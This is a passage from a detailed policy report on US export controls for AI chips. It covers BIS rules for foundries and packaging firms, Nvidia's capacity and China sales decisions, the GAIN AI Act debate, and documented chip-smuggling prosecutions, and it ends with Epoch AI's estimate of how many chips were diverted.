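A case usually starts with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and proposed penalty and gives the company 30 days to respond. The US government had taken no formal action against TSMC by April 2025. In August 2026, Moolenaar still called the $1 billion a "potential" penalty, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement since.

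Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. In 2023, the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, a fine of about 27 percent of the sales. At that rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million. TSMC's gross profit is a little over half of its revenue, so it probably earned more than $250 million on the Sophgo wafers and would still have made money after the fine.

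Facing the maximum fine of $1 billion, a foundry that cared only about this order would turn it down if it saw more than about a one in four chance of having to pay. TSMC has much more at stake than a single order. But fines on the scale of Seagate's would give a foundry little reason to investigate a customer whose story sounds plausible.

### The January 2025 rule: controlled unless shown otherwise

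BIS responded to the Sophgo case by changing what a foundry has to assume. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging firms must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data center chip if it comes from a 16/14-nanometer process or a finer one, or has non-planar transistors. Unless they can overcome this presumption, they need a license to ship the chip. Many phone and car processors use the same manufacturing processes, so BIS offered three ways to overcome it:

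- **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple, Tesla and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also created a category of authorized designers, which it has not vetted individually. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
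- **Packaging by an approved firm.** One of 24 packaging firms on a BIS list, including ASE and Amkor, can give the same attestation.

For products without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed ceiling would catch more of them every year.

The rule doesn't require anyone to count transistors one by one. It uses an approximation:

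approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The packaging firm or foundry adds up the results for the dies in the package. The total is a crude guide to AI performance, because a chip can have many transistors and do little AI arithmetic. But the foundry already knows the process and the die area, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's description.

BIS chose packaging as a checkpoint because a foundry may never see the finished product. Suppose a customer orders 300 mm² dies on a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimeter. Each die has 27 billion transistors, which is below the ceiling, but if the customer then has another company join two of them in one package, the product has 54 billion. The packaging firm, unlike the foundry, handles both dies together and knows whether HBM sits beside them. BIS therefore accepts a transistor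 count only from the company that packages the chip, which must be the foundry itself or an approved firm.

Authorized designers must give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a screening form for each designer, answering questions including whether the customer's name matches a US government blacklist, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. It must investigate any "yes" before proceeding.

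These checks would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so it could not have been an authorized designer, and TSMC would have needed a trusted packager to confirm that the chip had a low transistor count. A front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner would be harder to catch, because it could pass as an authorized designer if the foundry failed to discover the owner.

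BIS barred companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent from approved status because they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. But they could still use the two packaging routes. A Chinese designer of phone chips could keep using TSMC without a license, as long as TSMC or an approved firm packaged the chips and the transistor count was low enough.

### Eighteen months of doubt

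The January 2025 rule set a presumption for how foundries should classify a chip, but the requirement to get a license regardless of the chip's destination came from the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the legal effect of the presumption became unclear.

Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of its force. In her view, a foundry could once again ship advanced chips to an unvetted middleman in a third country such as Singapore or Malaysia. BIS had confirmed in guidance on May 31 that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents still needed a license anywhere in the world (National Law Review, *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, 2026). But the guidance is of limited help when the foundry doesn't know that its customer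 has a Chinese parent.

Kessler had told Congress that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls in any case. This fairly answers the charge that such sales had become legal, but not Warren's main concern, which was whether BIS still required foundries to get a license for unvetted customers that no one had yet shown to be fronts.

Moolenaar asked for the same clarification in August but was less alarmed. To his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule. Neither Moolenaar nor Warren identified a shipment that had reached China through the gap, and both asked BIS for more information. The gap existed on paper, but there is little public evidence that anyone used it.

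### What the November 2026 rule removed

Under BIS's November 2026 rule, which also limits data centers abroad, foundries and packaging firms need a license to ship a controlled data center chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). This requirement no longer depends on the Diffusion Rule.

According to National Law Review, the rule also closed both packaging routes to designers that are located in certain countries or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. These countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and any country that the United States restricts for national security reasons, over missile technology or under an arms embargo. China is restricted on all three grounds.

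Chinese designers can't become approved or authorized, so a low transistor count is no longer enough for them. A foundry has to treat even a modest chip they design on a 16-nanometer process as a data center chip and apply for a license.

Foundries and packaging firms have to screen new customers and re-screen existing ones. For each designer, they need to know where it is located, where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and whether it is approved or authorized. Location and parentage are separate tests. A Taiwanese subsidiary of a Shenzhen company fails because of its parent, while an independent startup in Kuala Lumpur fails because of its location. A foundry that previously relied on a packaging firm's transistor count may never have needed to trace the customer's ownership to its ultimate parent.

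### One design house under both rules

A hypothetical design house in Singapore, with a parent company in Shenzhen, designs a driver-assistance chip for cars. TSMC makes the chip on a 7-nanometer process, and ASE packages it in Taiwan with no other die and no HBM. The process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimeter, so the 150 mm² die has an approximated transistor count of 13.5 billion.

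Because the chip used a 7-nanometer process, the January 2025 rule required TSMC to start by presuming that it was a data center chip. The design house could not be approved or authorized because its parent was Chinese. But if ASE attested that the finished product had 13.5 billion transistors, less than half of the ceiling, TSMC and ASE could ship it without a license.

Under the November 2026 rule, ASE's attestation no longer helps. The design house fails both tests because it is located in Singapore and has a Chinese parent. It could move to a 28-nanometer process with planar transistors, to which the presumption doesn't apply, but the same circuit would take up roughly six times the area, or about 900 mm², which is more than a standard lithography machine can print as a single die. The design house would have to remove much of the circuit, find a foundry in China, or wait for TSMC to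 get a license.

The result for the same chip changes with the designer's location and parent:

| Location of designer | Headquarters of ultimate parent | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | No license, thanks to ASE's count | License needed; designer cannot be approved |
| Singapore | Singapore | No license, thanks to ASE's count | License needed unless BIS approves the designer |
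| Taiwan | Shenzhen | No license, thanks to ASE's count | License needed; designer cannot be approved |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | No license | No license |

The independent Singapore company loses its access even though it has no Chinese owner and its chip is the same. BIS has a reason to include such companies, since a front company can easily register in Singapore and hide who controls it, but the rule also restricts honest firms.

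### Held shipments and small designers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the paperwork to be light. It estimated that the January 2025 rule would lead to 375 more license applications a year, at just under half an hour each, or about 184 hours for the whole industry. In April 2026, it estimated in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* that extending a deadline would add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of work, about 19 hours per designer. These estimates cover the time spent filling in forms, but not the cost of a product that arrives late or never goes into production.

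These effects appeared within days of the November rule. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers had US licenses. Most Chinese designers would have to use 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

TSMC also held several shipments to designers outside China while it checked them, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule affected phone processors and other consumer chips and would hit many startups in Asia. TSMC has said only that it will comply with the rules where they apply. The number of shipments and the length of the delays are unknown, so the reports show that legitimate designers are affected but not how badly.

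Critics object mainly to the rule's breadth. The 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about ten years old and are used to make chips for televisions, phones and cars. BIS defended the broad presumption in January 2025, arguing that companies had asked for clear, objective tests and that the countries whose designers could be authorized supplied the vast majority of foundries' revenue. That is a good answer for foundries, but it does much less for small designers in other countries, whose orders are a very small share of a foundry's revenue. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027.

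Israel has many chip designers and is a close US partner, but it is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts that Israeli designers of advanced chips will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Approval favors established firms. BIS considers whether an applicant has a long history of buying advanced chips and a record of complying with export controls, and a startup with its first design has neither.

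Until December 31, 2026, designers in Taiwan and the eligible allied countries count as authorized without applying for approval. BIS extended this deadline from April 13 to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. After that, a designer has to apply to be authorized, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies. If BIS hasn't decided by then, a designer could lose its status even if it has done everything correctly. It could still use the packaging routes for smaller chips, but not for a large AI processor.

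A small designer usually has to absorb the cost of such a delay. If it spends $1 million a month on staff and software, a four-month wait costs it $4 million before it has sold any chips. It can hardly recover this by raising its price when customers can buy from a competitor that BIS has already approved. A foundry with a full order book loses much less, because it can give the production slot to another customer.

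## Manufacturing capacity: where restricted supply goes

Like a foundry, a chip designer that loses a Chinese order can sell to other customers if any are waiting. Many were waiting in 2026. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), customers' forecasts in August implied that its revenue would double over the next fiscal year, but Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70 percent because it could not get enough parts. It also expected supply to fall short until at least January 2028.

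### The inputs in short supply

An AI chip needs leading-edge wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so more of one doesn't yield more chips without enough of the others. Wafer capacity takes years to add. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Packaging lines need less exacting machines and can be built faster. TSMC roughly doubled the capacity of CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025.

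Memory was the tightest input in 2026. A new memory factory takes two years or more to build. Converting existing lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster, but HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so each conversion makes ordinary memory scarcer. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027, largely because of the AI boom.

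Buyers also need somewhere to put the chips. Jensen Huang said on the same call that land, power and buildings often have to be secured two or three years ahead.

### How designers reserve capacity

Designers cope with these delays by committing to purchases early. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and production capacity rose from $119 billion in late April 2026 to $279 billion in late July and $390 billion in late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Most of the increase came from multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia expects to take $69 billion of the total by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year and $118 billion later. It has also offered suppliers prepayments and other financial help to expand faster, and hopes this will let it grow by 75 percent instead of 70.

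Such contracts make it less risky for a supplier to build a factory, and they give Nvidia priority and a better price. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest type, in 2027. AMD, Google and other large customers would pay almost a quarter more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Customers who order late may find little left at any price. By September, Micron had contracts for more than 75 percent of its output for the next year, finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead* (2026) reports. So when an export control frees some of the capacity that Nvidia has reserved, Nvidia decides what to make with it.

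### What a lost market costs the seller

Suppose a designer can get enough parts for 100 chips a month. Each chip costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000, a gross margin of 75 percent, about the same as Nvidia's. The designer sells all 100, including 20 to Chinese customers, and earns a monthly gross profit of $2.25 million. Then the government bans sales to China.

If customers elsewhere want 130 chips a month, the designer sells them the 20 that would have gone to China and still makes $2.25 million. Even if the Chinese customers had been paying $32,000 per chip, the ban would cost the designer only $40,000 a month, less than 2 percent of its profit. The other customers gain because they get 100 of the 130 chips they want instead of 80.

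But if customers elsewhere want only 80 chips, the designer makes 20 fewer and loses the $22,500 profit on each, or $450,000 a month, a fifth of its total profit. If it has already made the 20 chips and can't sell them, it loses the production cost too, for a total of $600,000.

A binding supply contract has nearly the same effect as having made the chips, because the designer has to pay for the wafers and memory either way. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments protect it during a shortage but would make a fall in demand much more expensive. Huang reportedly told senior executives in August 2026 that he was worried about how much Nvidia had agreed to buy, because the large cloud companies were trying to rely less on its chips.

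When two products need the same scarce input, a chip designer earns more from the one with the higher profit per unit of that input. If memory is the bottleneck, a chip that makes $20,000 in profit and uses 140 gigabytes earns $143 per gigabyte, while one that makes $50,000 and uses 280 gigabytes earns $179. The designer would do better to use all its memory for the second chip, even though the first is profitable. Kress said in August that H200 sales to China were lowering Nvidia's average gross margin. Gross margin doesn't measure profit per gigabyte, but her statement suggests that Nvidia had little to gain from making more H200s for China.

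### What can be switched to another product

The cost of losing a market also depends on how far production has gone.

| When the market closes | What the designer can still do | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity reserved, nothing made | Order a different chip | Little, if the other chip uses similar lines |
| Dies made but not packaged | Use them in another product built on the same die | Their full cost, if no such product is selling |
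| HBM delivered but not attached | Put it in another chip that takes the same type | Little, while that type is in demand |
| Chip packaged | Sell it in another country | Most of its cost, if it was made only for China |

Even unused capacity can't be switched freely from one chip to another. The H200 uses TSMC's 4-nanometer process and HBM3E memory. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, needs a 3-nanometer process, HBM4 and a different version of CoWoS. TSMC can convert some of its machines from H200 to Rubin production, but this takes time. Blackwell chips are a closer match to the H200 because they also use a 4-nanometer process and HBM3E.

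Once the die and memory are packaged together, separating them for reuse is rarely practical, so the seller usually has to find another buyer for the finished chip. The H200 sells worldwide, but the H20 had few natural buyers outside China because customers elsewhere could get the full-speed version. Nvidia sold some H20s elsewhere but recovered only about 4 percent of what it had written off.

### The H20 halt of August 2025

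By August 2025 the US government had promised Nvidia licenses for the H20, but Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy it. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia had told Amkor, which did the chip's advanced packaging, to stop work and had also notified Samsung, which supplied the chip's HBM. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Asks Samsung, Amkor, and Foxconn to Pause H20 Production* (2025) also names Foxconn. By stopping at the packaging stage, Nvidia avoided using memory and dies that still had other uses to make chips that had almost none.

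The halt had no visible effect on Nvidia's total sales. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $46.7 billion for the quarter to July. Revenue rose to $57.0 billion in the quarter to October, and Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". The $10.3 billion increase was more than twice the $5 billion that Kress had given as the upper end of possible H20 sales.

One would expect this in a sold-out market, but it doesn't prove that parts meant for the H20 went into other chips. Nvidia was expanding so fast that its revenue would probably have risen anyway, and Blackwell chips mostly used newer memory than the H20 did. The three suppliers may have fared differently from Nvidia. A packaging line that loses H20 orders stays busy only if another customer has work that suits its machines.

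Strong demand for Blackwell chips did not prevent the earlier H20 write-down, because Nvidia had already made the H20s or committed to paying for them. Demand for other chips protects a seller from such losses only if it can still switch production to them.

### The H200 restart

Four months after the H20 halt, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Chinese companies then ordered more than 2 million of the chips for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock. Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reported that Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more, with work to begin in the second quarter of 2026.

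The orders were worth about $54 billion. The 1.3 million chips that Nvidia didn't have would have needed about 183 million gigabytes of HBM, at 141 gigabytes each. That much HBM could supply about 640,000 B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each.

TSMC had no idle lines to make H200 GPUs for Chinese customers. Nvidia would have had to divert capacity it had already paid for from other products, and making and packaging the chips would have taken more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers*. The Chinese government had not yet approved any imports. Nvidia reportedly responded by demanding full payment in advance, with no right to cancel even if the government blocked delivery, which passed most of the risk on to the buyers.

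In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its new system built around Rubin chips (relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*). The newspaper's source in Taiwan said Nvidia could not wait "in a state of limbo" while its more advanced products were in short supply (quoted in All About Industries' *Nvidia reportedly halts production of AI chips for China*). But on March 17 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters that the company had purchase orders from Chinese customers and was restarting production (Semafor, *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China*, 2026).

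Nvidia delivered few of the H200s reportedly ordered for China. Sales of these chips made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia made another $2.4 billion in licensed sales the following quarter before it stopped shipping. At $27,000 per chip, sales over the two quarters come to at most about 120,000 chips, or 6 percent of the reported orders.

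CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* also describes the stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong. The stockpile is close in size to the stock Nvidia had in December 2025, so many of the chips may have been made before the restart. Any that TSMC made afterward used wafers, packaging and memory that could have gone into chips for other customers. Whether Nvidia or the Chinese buyers bear the cost of the wait depends on how many buyers actually paid in advance.

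Nvidia could afford to drop the H200 for the Chinese market, resume it and drop it again because its revenue doubled over the year anyway. A supplier with weak demand would have had much stronger reasons to keep waiting for Beijing.

### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

Nvidia has kept to the prices in existing orders while its own costs rose, rather than auctioning scarce chips to the highest bidder. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent as a result. The shortage therefore partly results in a queue of buyers, and members of Congress have argued over who should be served first.

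The main proposal for putting American buyers first was the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* sets out what a company would have had to certify before exporting advanced chips:

- It had offered the chips to American buyers first.
- It had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one.
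- Foreign customers were not getting better prices or terms than American ones.
- Foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their own home market.

The advocacy group ARI (2025) urged Senate leaders to keep the measure in the bill. Elizabeth Warren, one of its sponsors, said that small American companies should not have to wait behind China's technology giants. Nvidia replied, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* cites this reply in arguing that the shortage did not exist.

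Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objects that a Chinese buyer who knew an American could take over the deal at the last moment would offer less for the chips. It also argues that "backlog" is hard to define, because it depends on what counts as a normal delivery time, and a factory problem at a supplier could create one unexpectedly. Brookings adds that power was a tighter limit than chips in the United States, citing statements by Amazon and Microsoft executives in October 2025.

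That was good evidence about two of the largest buyers at that time, but weak evidence about smaller ones, which wait longest when chips are short. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, analysts disagreed about how smaller buyers would be affected. Charlie Dai of Forrester expected most companies outside China to notice little difference. Manish Rawat of TechInsights thought waits for an H200 could reach six to nine months, with ordinary companies behind the big cloud providers, according to Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China* (2025). Nvidia then delivered so few H200s to China that neither forecast was really tested.

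The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, and Congress dropped it from the final defense act, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then put a similar condition into its January 2026 rule. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders for any of their advanced chips, not just the model they want to export. BIS says it will routinely check these certifications.

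Taken literally, this promise is hard to keep for a company whose customers want far more than it can make. It is easiest to keep for H200s already in stock, which need no new wafers, and harder for new ones, because the same 4-nanometer capacity could produce Blackwell chips for American buyers. But the rule lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account, so if every customer waits a year, a company can argue that a year is normal. BIS had approved nearly 900,000 chips by May despite the condition.

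Nvidia's statements support both sides. In December 2025 it said that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers. In November 2026 Kress said that BIS's new limits on data centers serving Chinese companies would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because so many customers were waiting for chips like Vera Rubin, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. If other buyers will take every chip that those data centers can't have, the data centers had been taking chips that other buyers wanted. Both statements can be true, because the first concerned an older chip with a large stock and the waiting customers may not be American. But Nvidia's broader claim that it never deprives American customers to serve others is hard to defend while its chips are sold out.

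On December 3, 2026, Nvidia chief executive Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. Huang said he did not know the bill's details, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to attach other limits on chip sales to the next defense act, including the AI Overwatch Act. The version of that act that a House committee approved in January would require licenses for chips above one performance level and ban exports to China of chips above a higher level.

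## Server makers and resellers: how chips are smuggled, and how many

Even if Nvidia sells every chip lawfully, some will still end up with restricted buyers in China, because a chip may change hands several times after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that all the diversions known by April 2026 went through middlemen.

### Where the seller loses sight of the user

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, some from server builders, and the rest through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that there are only a few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and that they rarely sell directly to users. The distributors supply many, mostly small resellers around the world.

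In a direct sale, Nvidia deals with the company that says it will run the chips. When a server builder makes the sale, the builder knows the customer, but Nvidia may not. If the servers then pass through a distributor and a reseller, Nvidia may never have contacted the only firm that has dealt with the user. Firms further up the supply chain have to rely on a written statement of who the end user is.

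Invoices don't help much in detecting smuggling either. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, about $10.2 billion. Nvidia said that customers centralize their invoicing there, and that US-based customers ordered over 99 percent of the controlled data center products it billed to Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties*. The large Singapore figure is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. But because honest customers often have chips billed to one country and shipped to another, a smuggler who does the same doesn't stand out.

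In the Aperia case in Singapore, prosecutors allege a false statement of this kind. They say that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that in November 2026 police charged a man whose two companies had allegedly bought 917 of Aperia's servers in 41 transactions. Servers in the case went on to Malaysia, and in March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister said he did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the charges are for fraud against the suppliers and for money laundering. A lawyer for Aperia's chief executive called the charges misguided.

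### What a seller has to know, and who checks

Under US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them, which includes being aware of a high probability that it does. Under BIS guidance, a seller must resolve red flags and must not "self-blind" by avoiding information. The foreign reseller is also liable, because US jurisdiction over the chips continues after they leave the country, but prosecutors usually have to get its owners extradited to try them in an American court.

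So willful ignorance is not a legal defense, but the government still has to show what a seller knew or chose not to find out, and a seller with a complete set of forged documents can say it saw no red flag. Like a foundry, the seller has little financial reason to check further if BIS is unlikely to discover the diversion.

BIS has few resources for detecting diversions. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the bureau's 2025 budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcing export controls. The $55 million also has to cover other controlled goods, including those that Russia seeks for its war in Ukraine. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. The White House asked Congress for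 $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026 and $450 million in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough.

Inspectors also need to know how many chips they should find. BIS's records show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a buyer over time, but its general record-keeping rules don't require the buyer to keep an inventory. An inspector who counts 500 servers in a warehouse may have no reliable way to tell whether there should be 800.

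### The Super Micro prosecution

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men in the largest smuggling case so far. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The main charge, conspiring to violate export controls, carries up to 20 years in prison.

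The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false documents so that Super Micro would approve the orders internally. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

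Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. This is the value of everything it ordered, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The only specific figure prosecutors give for diversion is at least $510 million worth of servers in the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also alleges, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. This implies that more than about $1.25 billion worth were diverted over the whole period, but prosecutors have not published a total.

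To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in the warehouses where Company-1 claimed to be keeping the real ones. Super Micro's compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025. According to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026), one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent photos and videos of the dummy servers.

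Prosecutors say the defendants reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and move them onto the replicas and their boxes. During the inspection, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials against a list received in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

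The Indian Express reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.

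Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that the alleged conduct broke its policies. The company opened an internal investigation in April 2026 and by August had taken "several personnel actions", Fortune (2026) reported. In his plea, Sun admitted that he took part in a conspiracy. No court has yet decided whether Liaw took part, how many servers reached China or what anyone else at Super Micro knew. Press reports have identified Company-1 as a Thai company and Alibaba as a recipient of the servers, but Alibaba denies receiving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

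### Hao Global, Earthmade and Megaspeed

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global have admitted to smuggling Nvidia H100s and H200s to China. Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina with more than $50 million that prosecutors traced to China, and the shipping documents described them as adapters and other ordinary computer parts. Prosecutors valued the scheme at $160 million but said they had stopped about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. At about $34,000 each, they would account for the other $60 million.

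Shortly before Sun's plea, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say Lui and others gave American manufacturers false papers about where the servers were going. NDTV Profit reports that one purchase order was for 27 servers with H100s at about $7.6 million. At that price, about $281,000 per server, $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 H100s at eight per server. Lui has yet to answer the allegations in court.

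Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, may be a much bigger case or a smaller one. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so could be in China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or with a lawful buyer elsewhere.

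The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. US officials have not said that they found any diverted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Singapore's police are investigating whether servers went from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over these declarations, but warned her for giving police information she knew was inaccurate. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Super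 Micro gave the police "limited cooperation". Super Micro replied that it had engaged with every request and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

### Estimating the total from diverted chips

Known cases are only part of the trade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that went missing on their way to lawful buyers and the other on chips for sale in China. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

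The diversion calculation starts with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025.

| Case | H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | 141,000 | One guilty plea; one trial due in March 2027 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Under investigation in the US and Singapore |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | Charges in Singapore |
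| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Seven smaller cases | About 11,000 | Mixture of court cases and press reports |
| Total, as Epoch AI gives it | About 282,000 | |

The estimates for Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 percent of the total. Both are high partly because Epoch AI assumes that many of the chips were Blackwell-generation B200s, which count as about 2.5 H100s each. They are also upper limits, because Epoch AI counts all $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers as diverted and all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing GPUs as smuggled.

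Epoch AI therefore reduces them. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then cuts the whole list by about a fifth, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have found:

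total smuggled = (alleged amount × share that is real and reached China) ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI runs this thousands of times with different values for each uncertain number, but a single calculation with middle values comes close. Three quarters of the Super Micro figure is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, and half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,500. The other cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000, and a cut of one fifth leaves 153,000. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

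| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
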